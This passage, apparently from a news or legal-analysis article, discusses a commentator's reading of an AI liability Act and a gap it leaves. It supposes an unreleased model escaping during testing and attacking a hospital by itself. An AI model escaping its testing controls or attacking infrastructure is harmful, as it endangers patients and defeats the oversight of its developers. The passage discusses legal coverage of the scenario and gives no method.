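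Scannell's reading may well be the more natural one, but it leads to a strange result. A developer would have duties under the Act if criminals misused a model it had released, but perhaps none if an unreleased and more dangerous model attacked a hospital by itself during a test. Scannell said the Act's drafters "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing. If the courts agree with him, the law will have to change to close the gap.
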